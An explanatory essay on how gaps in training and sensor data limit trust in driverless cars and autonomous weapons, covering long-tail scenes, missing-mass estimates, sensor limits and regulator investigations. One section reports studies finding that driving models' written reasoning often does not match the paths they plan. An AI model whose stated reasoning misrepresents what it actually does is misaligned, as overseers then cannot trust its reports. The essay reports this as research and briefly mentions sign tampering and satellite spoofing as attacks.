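# How gaps in training and sensor data limit trust in autonomous systems, and how much human control they leave necessary

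## What autonomous systems do with data, and the argument for human control

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts for some time without a person choosing each action. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind. Others include drones that fly a route by themselves and weapons that pick out targets from sensor readings.

All of these systems depend on data from several sources. Training data are the recorded or generated examples engineers used to build the system's learned parts. Sensor data are what cameras, radar, satellite positioning and other instruments record while the system is running. Virtual inputs come from outside the system's own sensors and include maps, network messages, simulations and synthetic examples. The categories overlap, since engineers often use simulated scenes as training data. Any of these data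 can be missing or wrong. Engineers, regulators and diplomats disagree about how far that should limit reliance on such systems and whether a person must watch them.

### One decision in a driverless car

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) distinguish the functions an autonomous vehicle has to perform, using the example of a car with three other vehicles around it, a pedestrian near the road and a traffic light ahead. The functions run in a cycle, which they say should take around a tenth of a second for safe driving. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 1.4 metres in that time.

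The cycle starts with sensing. Cameras record images, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) measure distance, and software combines the readings into one estimate of the surroundings, a step called sensor fusion. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, describes a component that fuses camera, radar and lidar readings over time.

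In the next step, recognition, a neural network sorts the readings into objects such as cars, pedestrians and lights, each with a position and a speed. It can do so only because engineers trained it on many examples, so training data first affect the decision here. The software then assembles the objects into a model of the scene. Sifakis and Harel note that it can add a prerecorded map at this point, which is the clearest example of a virtual input. The map might supply a lane marking that a parked lorry hides from the cameras.

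The software also has to predict whether the pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. No instrument measures this, so the software estimates it from patterns in how other pedestrians have moved.

Sifakis and Harel divide decision-making into goal management and planning. In goal management, the software chooses from a predefined set the goals that are compatible in the current scene. Some goals are to avoid something, above all a collision, and others are to achieve something, such as arriving, saving fuel or giving a comfortable ride. In planning, the software computes a sequence of commands to meet the selected goals. In Waymo's cars, a learned model generates the path, and a separate layer of onboard software checks it. The commands then go to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and the next cycle begins with new sensor readings.

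Waymo runs a slower process alongside this fast one, using a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together. The model was trained with the help of Google's Gemini and its general knowledge. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lanes may be physically clear, but the model can contribute a signal that leads the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo (2026) still describes the system as combining rapid sensor fusion for control with slower reasoning for rare situations.

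Virtual inputs are also used long before a trip, when Waymo trains its driving software partly in a simulator that rewards or penalizes the software's actions. Waymo (2026) reports driving billions of miles in virtual worlds, and its newest simulator generates artificial camera and lidar images.

Of the data used in the decision about the pedestrian, only the sensor readings describe that pedestrian. The rest comes from other people and streets, the same street on an earlier day, or artificial scenes, and it helps only as far as the present situation resembles it.

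The stages are not always this separate. In 2022 Sifakis and Harel counted Waymo among the companies that relied solely on "end-to-end" machine learning, in which a system learns the whole process from sensor readings to driving commands. They objected that such systems are too hard to explain for critical uses. Waymo later described a mixed design, whose components exchange learned numerical summaries but also produce explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also calls the design a hybrid, though with a vision-language part close to what Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe. Where the stages merge, investigators will find it harder to tell after a crash whether the software missed a pedestrian or detected her but mispredicted her movements.

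### Autonomy, operating limits and trustworthiness

Sifakis and Harel contrast autonomous systems with automated ones, such as thermostats and lifts, which pursue simple goals by fixed rules. Many systems fall between a lift and a driverless taxi. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals and treats it as a matter of degree. It distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, the ability to determine the best course of action. A highly intelligent system may have little autonomy, because people choose how much to give it.

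The usual scale for automation in road vehicles is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and the system. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, because the system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by stopping at the roadside. A Level 5 system can do the same in any place and weather that a human driver could manage. A driverless taxi that serves only part of a city is Level 4. Manufacturers assign these levels according to what they designed a system to do, so a high level does not show that the system does it well.

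SAE International, an engineering standards body, avoids the word "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside sources for important functions, including data collection. SAE calls a vehicle that depends on them this way "cooperative".

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. One of SAE International's examples is a system that works only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings, and all these conditions must hold at once. But a car can be inside its domain and still meet something its training data do not cover. In another SAE example, a car comes upon unannounced roadworks within its domain and cannot find a way round them. The description of a domain is general and written in advance, so it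 cannot include every event that will happen there.

Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system for a stated task in stated conditions. In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt (2018) describes trust as a psychological state in which people make themselves vulnerable because they are confident that others will not exploit them, and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever they rely on. How much people trust a system can easily differ from how trustworthy it is. Devitt observes that people use online services whose privacy policies they do not trust, and that a single strange error, such as software labelling wavy lines as a starfish, can end trust in a program with a good record.

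She adds that trustworthiness is specific to a domain of activity, and that anyone who extends it to another domain must justify doing so. Waymo, for instance, reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, it is evidence about the streets where Waymo operates, and it would need further support before anyone could conclude much from it about a different city or climate.

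### Four conditions for the data

According to Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study of weapons, an autonomous system performs as desired only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used in its development and testing. UNIDIR (2021), which published the study, specified that the system gathers these data from its environment. There are examples from driving of each condition failing.

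An accident in San Francisco in late 2023 shows what can happen when sensor data is incomplete. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. Cummings (2026) explains in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that driverless cars have no sensors for objects under the vehicle. The car moved towards the kerb and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

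Data can also be plentiful but irrelevant to the decision a system has to make. Cummings, an engineer and former navy pilot, lists flooded roads among the hazards that Waymo's cars have driven into. Lidar cannot measure the depth of water, so no number of lidar readings from a flooded street will show whether the car can get through.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* recounts an experiment in which a working camera picked up false information about the speed limit. Researchers put tape on a sign for 35 miles an hour so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated as if the limit were 85.

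Unlike completeness, relevance and accuracy, which concern only the live data, alignment depends on how the live data relate to the training data. Live data can therefore meet the first three criteria and still be misaligned. Cummings mentions collisions between driverless cars and reversing trucks. She says the networks infer the next likely action from patterns in past data, which generalises badly when other road users behave unexpectedly. Reversing trucks are a plausible case of misalignment, though outsiders cannot check how many the training data contained.

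In war, an enemy may also tamper with the data. Holland Michel concluded that autonomous systems used in war will inevitably fail in ways no one can anticipate, and he called these failures "known unknowns".

### Forms of human control

"Human control" covers several arrangements, and people who demand it often mean different ones. SAE International therefore discourages the word "control" and prefers to specify who performs which part of the driving.

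In direct operation, a person steers, brakes and accelerates, either from inside the vehicle or remotely over a data link. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

Direct supervision means that a person watches the system while it runs and can correct or stop it. This is the driver's job in a Level 2 car. It is more demanding than being available, because a supervisor has to notice trouble without an alarm. The person in a Level 3 car must respond to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to responding to a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which a person can do without having monitored it beforehand.

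With remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control of steering and braking, and a distant person supplies information or advice when the software cannot resolve a situation. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks, and the car follows it.

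People can also control a system before it acts, by approving a particular action or by limiting where, when and how the system may operate. An operational design domain is one such limit. Spazian and colleagues report that some states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons held that effective control need not be direct or manual. The UNIDIR research they summarise found that many critical decisions about the use of force come well before anyone activates a weapon.

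Cummings claims that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote operators. If she is right, driverless taxis still need people, but that does not mean someone is supervising each car. An operator who answers requests from many vehicles may be watching none of them between requests.

### The argument for direct supervision

Much of the case for keeping a person in charge of autonomous systems can be set out as an argument with five premises:

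1. A learned system performs as tested only in conditions that its data represent.
2. In open surroundings it will meet other conditions, some of them dangerous.
3. It cannot reliably tell when this happens.
4. A human supervisor can tell, and can act in time.
5. Without that supervisor the remaining risk is too high.

Therefore direct human supervision remains necessary.

Cummings writes that a driverless car can give the illusion of safe driving while its surroundings closely match its training data, but that serious problems can emerge when they do not.

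The argument supports supervision in particular, rather than human control in general, because of the third premise. If a car always detected the limits of its data, it could stop or request remote assistance, and nobody would need to watch it between requests. The fourth premise contains two claims, and one can be false while the other is true, because a person may notice a danger too late to act, or have enough time but not be looking.

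The fifth premise is partly a value judgement, because it compares the remaining risk with a standard that the argument does not specify. The standard might be the average human driver, a sober and attentive driver, or something stricter for machines than for people. If dangerous gaps in the data are real but extremely rare, the risk may be tolerable with nobody watching. Someone who accepts the earlier premises could still hold that remote assistance, or tight limits set in advance, would reduce the risk enough.

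Cummings disagrees with the argument when it comes to weapons. She considers the data gaps serious and expects weapons to fail in much the same ways as driverless cars, but she thinks they move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully. Instead of direct supervision, she recommends much more physical testing, with human certification before use.

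## Situations missing from the training data

Researchers can put rough numbers on the first two premises of the argument for supervision, that training data represent only some conditions and that a system will meet others. They can count what a dataset contains and run driving models on scenes it lacks.

### Why models learn rare cases badly

Engineers usually train a driving model to minimise its average error over all the examples, and common scenes dominate that average. If one kind of scene makes up 3 of every 10,000 examples, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, which a slight improvement in ordinary lane-keeping would more than offset. The model also has few examples of rare scenes to generalise from. If the data contain three overturned lorries and all three lie on a motorway at dusk, the model has no examples that would teach it to recognise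 an overturned lorry independently of the dusk.

Difficult scenes, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture lying in the road, make up about 0.03% of driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched logs covering 6,391,012 miles for such scenes. An automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers kept some 30% of those. Engineers call these scenes the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes models that learn by imitating recorded driving as still brittle in the long tail, because they have so few examples to imitate.

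Public datasets consist mostly of routine driving. In nuScenes, one of the most popular, driving straight and regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres, according to Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. In September 2026, *AnchorReasoning*, which introduces a dataset of unusual scenes, still described most existing datasets as dominated by routine driving. Engineers can give rare examples extra weight in training, but this doesn't help with scenes that nobody recorded.

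### Shifted conditions and bad labels

Training data can also lack situations that are common where the system is used. This can happen under distribution shift, when the conditions a system meets in use differ from those its training data represent, for instance in a new city, season or country. A model trained in a warm city may have millions of examples of ordinary traffic but none in snow. If the car then drives somewhere snow is common, the missing situation is not a long-tail event there, and more driving in the warm city will not record it. Conversely, *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) points out that a check for distribution shift may correctly find none while a model still lacks examples of many rare situations.

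Sometimes the scene is in the data but its label is wrong, missing or ambiguous. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case, found when a vision-language model was used to classify the weather in images from northern Europe. Of the 200 images that annotators had marked as clear, the model labelled 53 as "snow", and in 47 of those it also identified a snow-covered road. The annotators probably meant that no snow was falling, while the model's label reflected snow on the ground. Training a car on the annotators' labels would teach it that a snow-covered road can count as clear. Missing labels also limit a dataset. A recording with boxes drawn around vehicles, but no record of where they went next, is of little use for teaching prediction.

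### Estimating how much is still unseen

Nobody can list the situations that a dataset lacks, but statisticians can estimate how often they will come up. The method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. In the notation that Pal and colleagues use, the Good–Turing estimate is

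P(next case is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of cases collected and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them.

This works because removing a case from the collection leaves no others of its kind if, and only if, that kind appeared once. The share of cases that would have been new to the rest is therefore f₁/n, and the next case should be new about as often.

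Suppose a company has collected 10,000 unusual scenes and sorted them into kinds, and 400 of the kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next unusual scene will be of a kind missing from the collection is then 400/10,000, or 4%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of this estimate at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of scenes. With 10,000 scenes, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points, so the 4% would be fairly precise.

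The 4% applies to unusual scenes, not to all driving. If unusual scenes took up 0.03% of miles, as in Waymo's logs, unseen kinds of scene would take up about 0.0012%, or 12 in every million miles. A private motorist might never drive one of those miles, but a large fleet would drive them regularly.

This holds only if the cases are independent draws from the conditions that the system will face, and driving data tend not to be. If twenty cars film the same road closure, a kind of case that should count once counts twenty times, and the estimate comes out too low. Scenes that engineers found by searching for particular hazards are not random draws either. A sample from one city also gives no estimate for another, so the method measures the long tail but does not help with distribution shift.

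Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues show how much this matters with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in hospital records sorted by diagnosis, but thin coverage is to be expected with only 275 admissions. Neither result measures the size of the gap in driving. But the 400 in the invented example could have been 40 or 4,000 if the company had sorted its scenes more coarsely or more finely.

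A system may still act correctly in a scene missing from its training data. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-covered cases and its accuracy on the rest, each weighted by how common those cases are. If unseen scenes make up 4% of the total, and a model acts correctly in 60% of them and in 99% of familiar scenes, its overall accuracy is 97.4%, a respectable figure that conceals how much worse the model does in unseen scenes. A developer can therefore raise overall accuracy by collecting more of the missing scenes or by building a model that copes better without them.

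### Searching driving logs for rare scenes

Developers already hold far more footage than anyone has watched, so they can start by searching it for scenes missing from the training data. Waymo's engineers sorted scenes into 11 categories, including construction, cut-ins, debris and special vehicles. They applied rules to the labels that Waymo's software had already attached to objects, tracks and maps, and used Google's Gemini model to look for specific unusual objects. After human review, they published 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, with views from eight cameras.

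*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a system that searches driving footage for relevant scenes and runs on a single consumer graphics card. An object detector first lists everything in the image that might matter, including detections with a confidence as low as 0.15. Several vision-language models then check the list against the image and can reject errors, such as a poster detected as a pedestrian. Another model combines their reports, and a fixed set of rules penalises any object that lacks support. On nuScenes footage, the system achieved a recall of 0.966, meaning that it found nearly all the relevant scenes in a hand-checked set. CLIP, a common method of matching images to text, achieved 0.475. These are one independent researcher's own figures, but the gap is large.

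Both searches depend heavily on a list of things to look for. Guillen-Perez gives the detector terms such as "orange drum" and "puddle", adapted from Waymo's categories. That should work well for familiar hazards such as overturned lorries, and less well for hazards nobody has thought to name, though Waymo also adds scenes that people selected by hand. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warned that if the tail of rare hazards is heavy enough, finding enough of the unknown ones to be confident of safety may be economically infeasible. Better search tools make it cheaper to find events already in the logs, but developers need more driving or artificial scenes to cover events that no car has yet encountered.

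### Hundreds of datasets, few of them in use

Recording in new places is expensive, but researchers have already done a good deal of it. Yoo and colleagues gathered more than 26,000 papers that cite at least one of five well-known driving datasets. They used a language model to pick out those that seemed to introduce new recordings from real roads, then checked the results by hand. This left 647 papers (their appendix gives 642), published between 2012 and 2026, with data from nearly 50 countries.

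Yoo and colleagues used citations to measure which datasets other researchers rely on. A few datasets received the overwhelming majority of citations, while hundreds received few or none. The three dominant datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, come from a handful of cities in Germany, Singapore and the United States. Citations are a rough measure, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers cite datasets they have not used and use some they do not cite. Citation counts also favour older work, and the search would have missed any dataset whose paper cited none of the five. Still, these errors alone are very unlikely to explain such a lopsided pattern.

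Two current models were tested to see whether the neglected data contain situations that such models cannot handle. Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path, was run without further training on recordings of bad weather in northern Europe and dense traffic in India. It misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users and coped badly with unpredictable behaviour. SAM3, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images, failed to pick out some regional types of emergency vehicle and some road surfaces in bad weather.

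These tests show that failures exist, but not how common they are. Yoo and colleagues present selected examples, without failure rates or a comparison with the same models on familiar streets. In their weather test, which does give rates, the three vision-language models recognised the fog in 9%, 5% and 4% of 100 images of light fog at night, against 95% or 96% for dense fog by day. The task was to tag images, not to drive, so a car might slow down correctly without naming the fog. But developers use such models to sort footage, and a search for foggy nights using these three would miss most of the light fog.

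Combining the datasets would widen coverage, but it is difficult in practice. Research groups mount different cameras and lidars at different heights, and even small changes in sensor placement can noticeably degrade a model's performance. They also use different file formats and coordinate systems and follow different rules for drawing boxes around vehicles, so anyone adding a dataset has to write new conversion software. Labels that suit one task may be useless for another. Incompatible licences can prevent people from combining data at all, and download links stop working when students graduate or grants run out.

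Companies keep much larger collections separate to protect commercial secrets. Waymo drew its 4,021 clips from logs of millions of miles and replaced the city names with letters for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot compare the coverage with a map. Companies also record mainly where they expect to do business. In May 2026 Waymo served 11 American metropolitan areas, while Yoo and colleagues estimate that the world has over 12,000 cities. NVIDIA has released driving data from 25 countries, all in Europe or North America.

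Researchers may neglect many of these datasets because the data is poor. Yoo and colleagues reply that nobody has a systematic way to separate bad datasets from specialised ones that would be valuable. That is fair, but it leaves open how many of the 647 are worth combining. Combining them might not help much either. A public competition on Waymo's difficult scenes scored models from 0 to 10, on a scale set by human raters' scores for sample paths. A model called Poutine scored 7.99 after training on Waymo's clips and one other dataset. HMVLM, trained on the clips alone, scored 7.74, and AutoVLA, trained on three datasets, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra data clearly helps systems built on language models and does little for some other designs. But the competing systems also differed in their training methods, so the scores do not show how much the extra data mattered.

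### Can general models do without the missing examples?

A developer might reply that gaps in driving data will soon stop mattering. Large models are trained on text and images of almost everything, so a car built on one could use reasoning to handle a scene that no driving log contains. Few human drivers have practised avoiding a sofa in the road, and they manage in much the same way.

*Alpamayo-R1* makes the strongest published case for this approach. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion. A vision-language network then writes a short explanation that links what is visible to a decision, and a separate decoder turns the result into a path for roughly the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained the model on explanations tied to specific driving decisions, then rewarded it for good reasoning and for paths that matched the reasoning. In NVIDIA's own tests, its planning was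 up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than that of a version that only predicts paths, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also reports that the whole process took 99 milliseconds, just under the tenth of a second that Sifakis and Harel allow for a driving cycle.

*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large model in the cloud to describe the hazards and suggest a cautious plan, and a smaller driving model uses the description as an extra input. The paper reports better planning than recent competitors on Waymo's difficult scenes. But the descriptions were prepared in advance, so the experiments do not show that a moving car could get them in time.

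As an independent check, Wagner and colleagues recorded 1,000 unusual scenes over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and fast overtaking, and scored the paths that different models planned. A path like an expert's earns up to 10 points. A sensible path at the wrong speed earns up to 7, a path that departs from the route instruction earns up to 4, and a path that leads to a crash earns 0. They also measured how often every action in a model's written reasoning matched its planned path.

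| Model | Type | Mean score | Scenes with full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | driving, with reasoning | 3.13 | 29% |
| UniAD | driving, no reasoning | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | driving, no reasoning | 3.52 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general-purpose | 3.57 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general-purpose | 4.05 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general-purpose | 4.18 | 33% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | driving, with reasoning | 4.69 | 16% |
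| Alpamayo 2 | driving, with reasoning | 5.06 | 14% |

The scores give the reply some support. General-purpose models not specially trained for driving did better than two dedicated driving systems, and the best results came from a design that combines general knowledge with driving data. Yet the best average was only 5.06. Wagner and colleagues say the typical path was safe but ignored the instruction, so this score does not mean that the cars would have crashed half the time. The test also did not simulate how other road users would react. Flash and Haiku are built for speed and low cost, so larger models might well score higher, though they would also need to run fast enough in a car.

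The test does call into question whether the written reasoning is responsible for the improvement. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5 as having the same architecture as R1, with extra training to bring its reasoning and actions into line, but in Wagner and colleagues' scenes its reasoning and actions matched fully only 16% of the time. When they hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path, the model's score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. In eight of the ten reasoning models they tested, the written plan was better than the path. A model might write that the right side of the lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer left, and then plan to carry straight on at the same speed. These results need not contradict NVIDIA's, because training a model to explain its decisions could improve its driving even if the model makes little use of the explanation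 on the road.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety more directly. For 151 of Waymo's difficult scenes, people compared a model's path with an expert driver's and judged whether the difference introduced a new threat. They found one in 65% of the paths from the researchers' own reconstruction of Poutine, the model that had done so well in Waymo's competition, and in 51% of those from RAP, a planner of a different design. The definition of a threat was broad and included possible future risks and poor-quality driving. Threats in the collision category were less common, at 17% of scenes for Poutine and 9% for RAP, but these are high rates for a car driving without human supervision.

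The two planners also tended to fail in the same scenes, with a 73% overlap between the sets in which they created threats. If overlap means the scenes both got wrong divided by the scenes either got wrong, independent failures at these rates would produce an overlap of only about 40%. A second model would therefore be a weaker safeguard than one that failed independently, because much of the difficulty comes from the scenes themselves.

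### New parts and new combinations

A scene can be unfamiliar to an autonomous system in two ways. It may contain an object, surface or behaviour that the training data lack, such as a type of ambulance found in only one country. Or it may contain only familiar elements, but in a new combination. The training data may include many examples of roadworks, police officers, red lights and heavy rain, but none of an officer waving cars through a red light beside roadworks in the rain.

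The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten kinds of weather and light, 20 road layouts and 30 behaviours of other road users make 60 parts and 6,000 combinations. Adding 20 kinds of obstacle gives 80 parts and 120,000 combinations. A company could plausibly film all 80 parts, but its 10,000 unusual scenes could cover at most a twelfth of the combinations. The Good–Turing estimate for the same collection could be near zero for parts and very high for combinations.

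General models should help most with new objects, since an object missing from driving logs may still appear somewhere on the internet. The evidence for this is mixed, though, as SAM3, a general model, failed on regional emergency vehicles. New combinations also require the model to work out how familiar things affect one another and then act on the answer. Most of Wagner and colleagues' scenes seem to be of this kind, with closures, darkness and bad weather in unusual arrangements. The models' written plans for these scenes suggest that many get the interaction roughly right, but their paths show that they often fail to turn it into driving. One plausible explanation is that the internet has many descriptions of what to do at a closed lane but very few recordings of the steering involved.

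None of these studies sorted its scenes by type of novelty, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone else to do it. Light fog at night, for example, is hard to sort. It could be a new combination of two familiar conditions, since one of the models recognised dense fog by day in 96% of images and snow at night in 90%. Or faint fog in the dark may leave too little trace in a camera image for any amount of training data to have helped.

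A learned system may not perform as tested outside the situations its data cover, but on present evidence it does not always fail there. The better models retain much of their ability in unfamiliar scenes, though unevenly, and a good average score on difficult scenes has not guaranteed safe paths. We can be more confident that unfamiliar scenes will keep appearing, because the number of possible combinations of circumstances grows faster than any fleet can record them.

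## What sensors miss, misread or can be made to misread

More training examples don't help when the sensors fail to capture what the software needs to recognise. A model trained on thousands of images of lorries in fog may still miss a lorry that the fog hides from the camera. Even a common condition such as a low sun can blind a camera. The first two premises of the argument for supervision can therefore hold for live data even if the training data are excellent.

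### What each sensor measures

A camera measures how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate that from an object's apparent size, its movement between frames or the difference between two cameras' views. Direct sunlight can push part of an image to maximum brightness, and the software then cannot distinguish anything in that part. Fog scatters light, so contrast falls exponentially with distance:

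C(d) = C₀e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β describes how thick the fog is. If 5% of the contrast remains at 100 metres, about 22% remains at 50 metres and only 1% at 150.

Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. It also measures how fast an object is approaching, because movement changes the frequency of the echo. Glare has no effect on it, and fog and dust have little. It measures direction much less precisely. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a wavelength of 4 millimetres, typical for cars, and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that comes to about 4 metres at 100 metres. A traffic lane is narrower than this, so such a radar may not show whether a stopped car is in the lane or beside it. Radar also cannot pick up the markings on a sign or the colour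 of a traffic light.

Lidar times pulses of laser light in the same way and gives much sharper shapes, but its beams spread apart with distance. Beams 0.2 degrees apart land about 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a narrow pole can fall between them. Cummings mentions long, thin objects as a lidar blind spot, and Waymo's cars have run into poles and gates. Fog and spray can reflect a pulse back before it reaches anything solid, and still water may reflect it away from the sensor.

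A satellite positioning receiver, such as a GPS unit, measures when signals arrive from satellites some 20,000 kilometres away. It needs signals from at least four satellites to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 30 metres. Tunnels block the signals, and tall buildings reflect them, which makes the satellite seem farther away than it is. Even a perfect fix gives only the receiver's own position, so the system needs other sensors or a map to find out what is around it.

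### Four faults and their remedies

These limits lead to four kinds of fault, and what cures one can be useless against another.

| Fault | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing measured | A lorry hides a pedestrian | A different sensor or viewpoint, or slowing down |
| Noisy measurement | Lidar distances vary by a few centimetres | Averaging several readings |
| False object | Software takes a radar echo from a bridge for a stopped car | Waiting for confirmation before braking |
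| Deliberately false signal | A transmitter imitates navigation satellites | Authentication, or comparison with a source the attacker does not control |

Noise is the easiest of these to reduce. If the errors are random and independent, averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so averaging nine readings that each have a typical error of 3 centimetres reduces it to about 1 centimetre. But averaging does not reduce a constant error, because every reading is wrong by the same amount.

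Waiting to confirm an obstacle reduces false detections but delays braking. If a car's software checks for obstacles ten times a second and reports one that isn't there once in a million checks, it would make a false detection about every 28 hours of driving. Requiring the obstacle to appear in three checks in a row would remove many of these errors, though not those caused by a shadow that stays in view. It would also delay braking for a real pedestrian by two-tenths of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 3 metres.

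Deliberate deception is harder to filter out because an attacker can choose a signal that looks normal. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* that attackers could put up doctored road signs. The speed-limit sign altered with tape would have looked much the same in every frame, so averaging the frames would only have increased the software's confidence in the wrong number.

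A working sensor can still miss something because its view is blocked. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its driving software after a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had followed a traffic officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view before the crash. A sharper camera would not have seen through the obstruction. Software that remembered the officer and waited might have avoided the crash, although the published description is too brief to be sure.

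### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone, and a driver must watch the road. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into how the system performs in poor visibility.

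NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

With one second's warning at 60 miles an hour, even a driver who reacted instantly could not stop in time. The car covers about 27 metres in that second and needs roughly 45 metres to stop under hard braking.

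Tesla has worked on two remedies. It began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that it would not have affected the other six. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means working from the camera's raw readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not light that fog or dust had scattered before it reached the lens.

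In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage from which it can seek a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). In July the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. It asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for Tesla's reasons for a 2024 update that changed the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used to train the detection software. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, and in October 2026 Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis.

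Nine crashes among millions of cars is a small number, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far FSD has driven in glare or fog. The true number may be higher because NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. It is also unclear how much difference radar would have made. The internal document's title is suggestive, but NHTSA has published neither its contents nor a comparison of crash rates with and without radar.

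The case is still good evidence for the second premise. The letter to Tesla describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and distinguishes them from ordinary rain and darkness, which a car can handle with its wipers and headlights. A system that struggles in glare will therefore have trouble on many sunny evenings, even when nothing else unusual happens. Yet Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" in one of the posts that NHTSA asked it to justify.

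### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, but it slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Cummings counts flooded roads among the missed detections of driverless cars, but in this case the car did detect the water. Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation.

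The car had no measurement of the water's depth, which neither lidar nor a camera can provide. A human driver cannot measure it either, but can guess from a half-submerged kerb or the trouble another car is having, and can turn round when in doubt. Waymo's software had enough information to be cautious, but it only slowed the car, which was not enough. The failure was therefore partly one of planning, and Waymo could correct that part without a new sensor by having the car stop whenever depth is uncertain. The car would then sometimes stop for harmless puddles, which is dangerous on a fast road.

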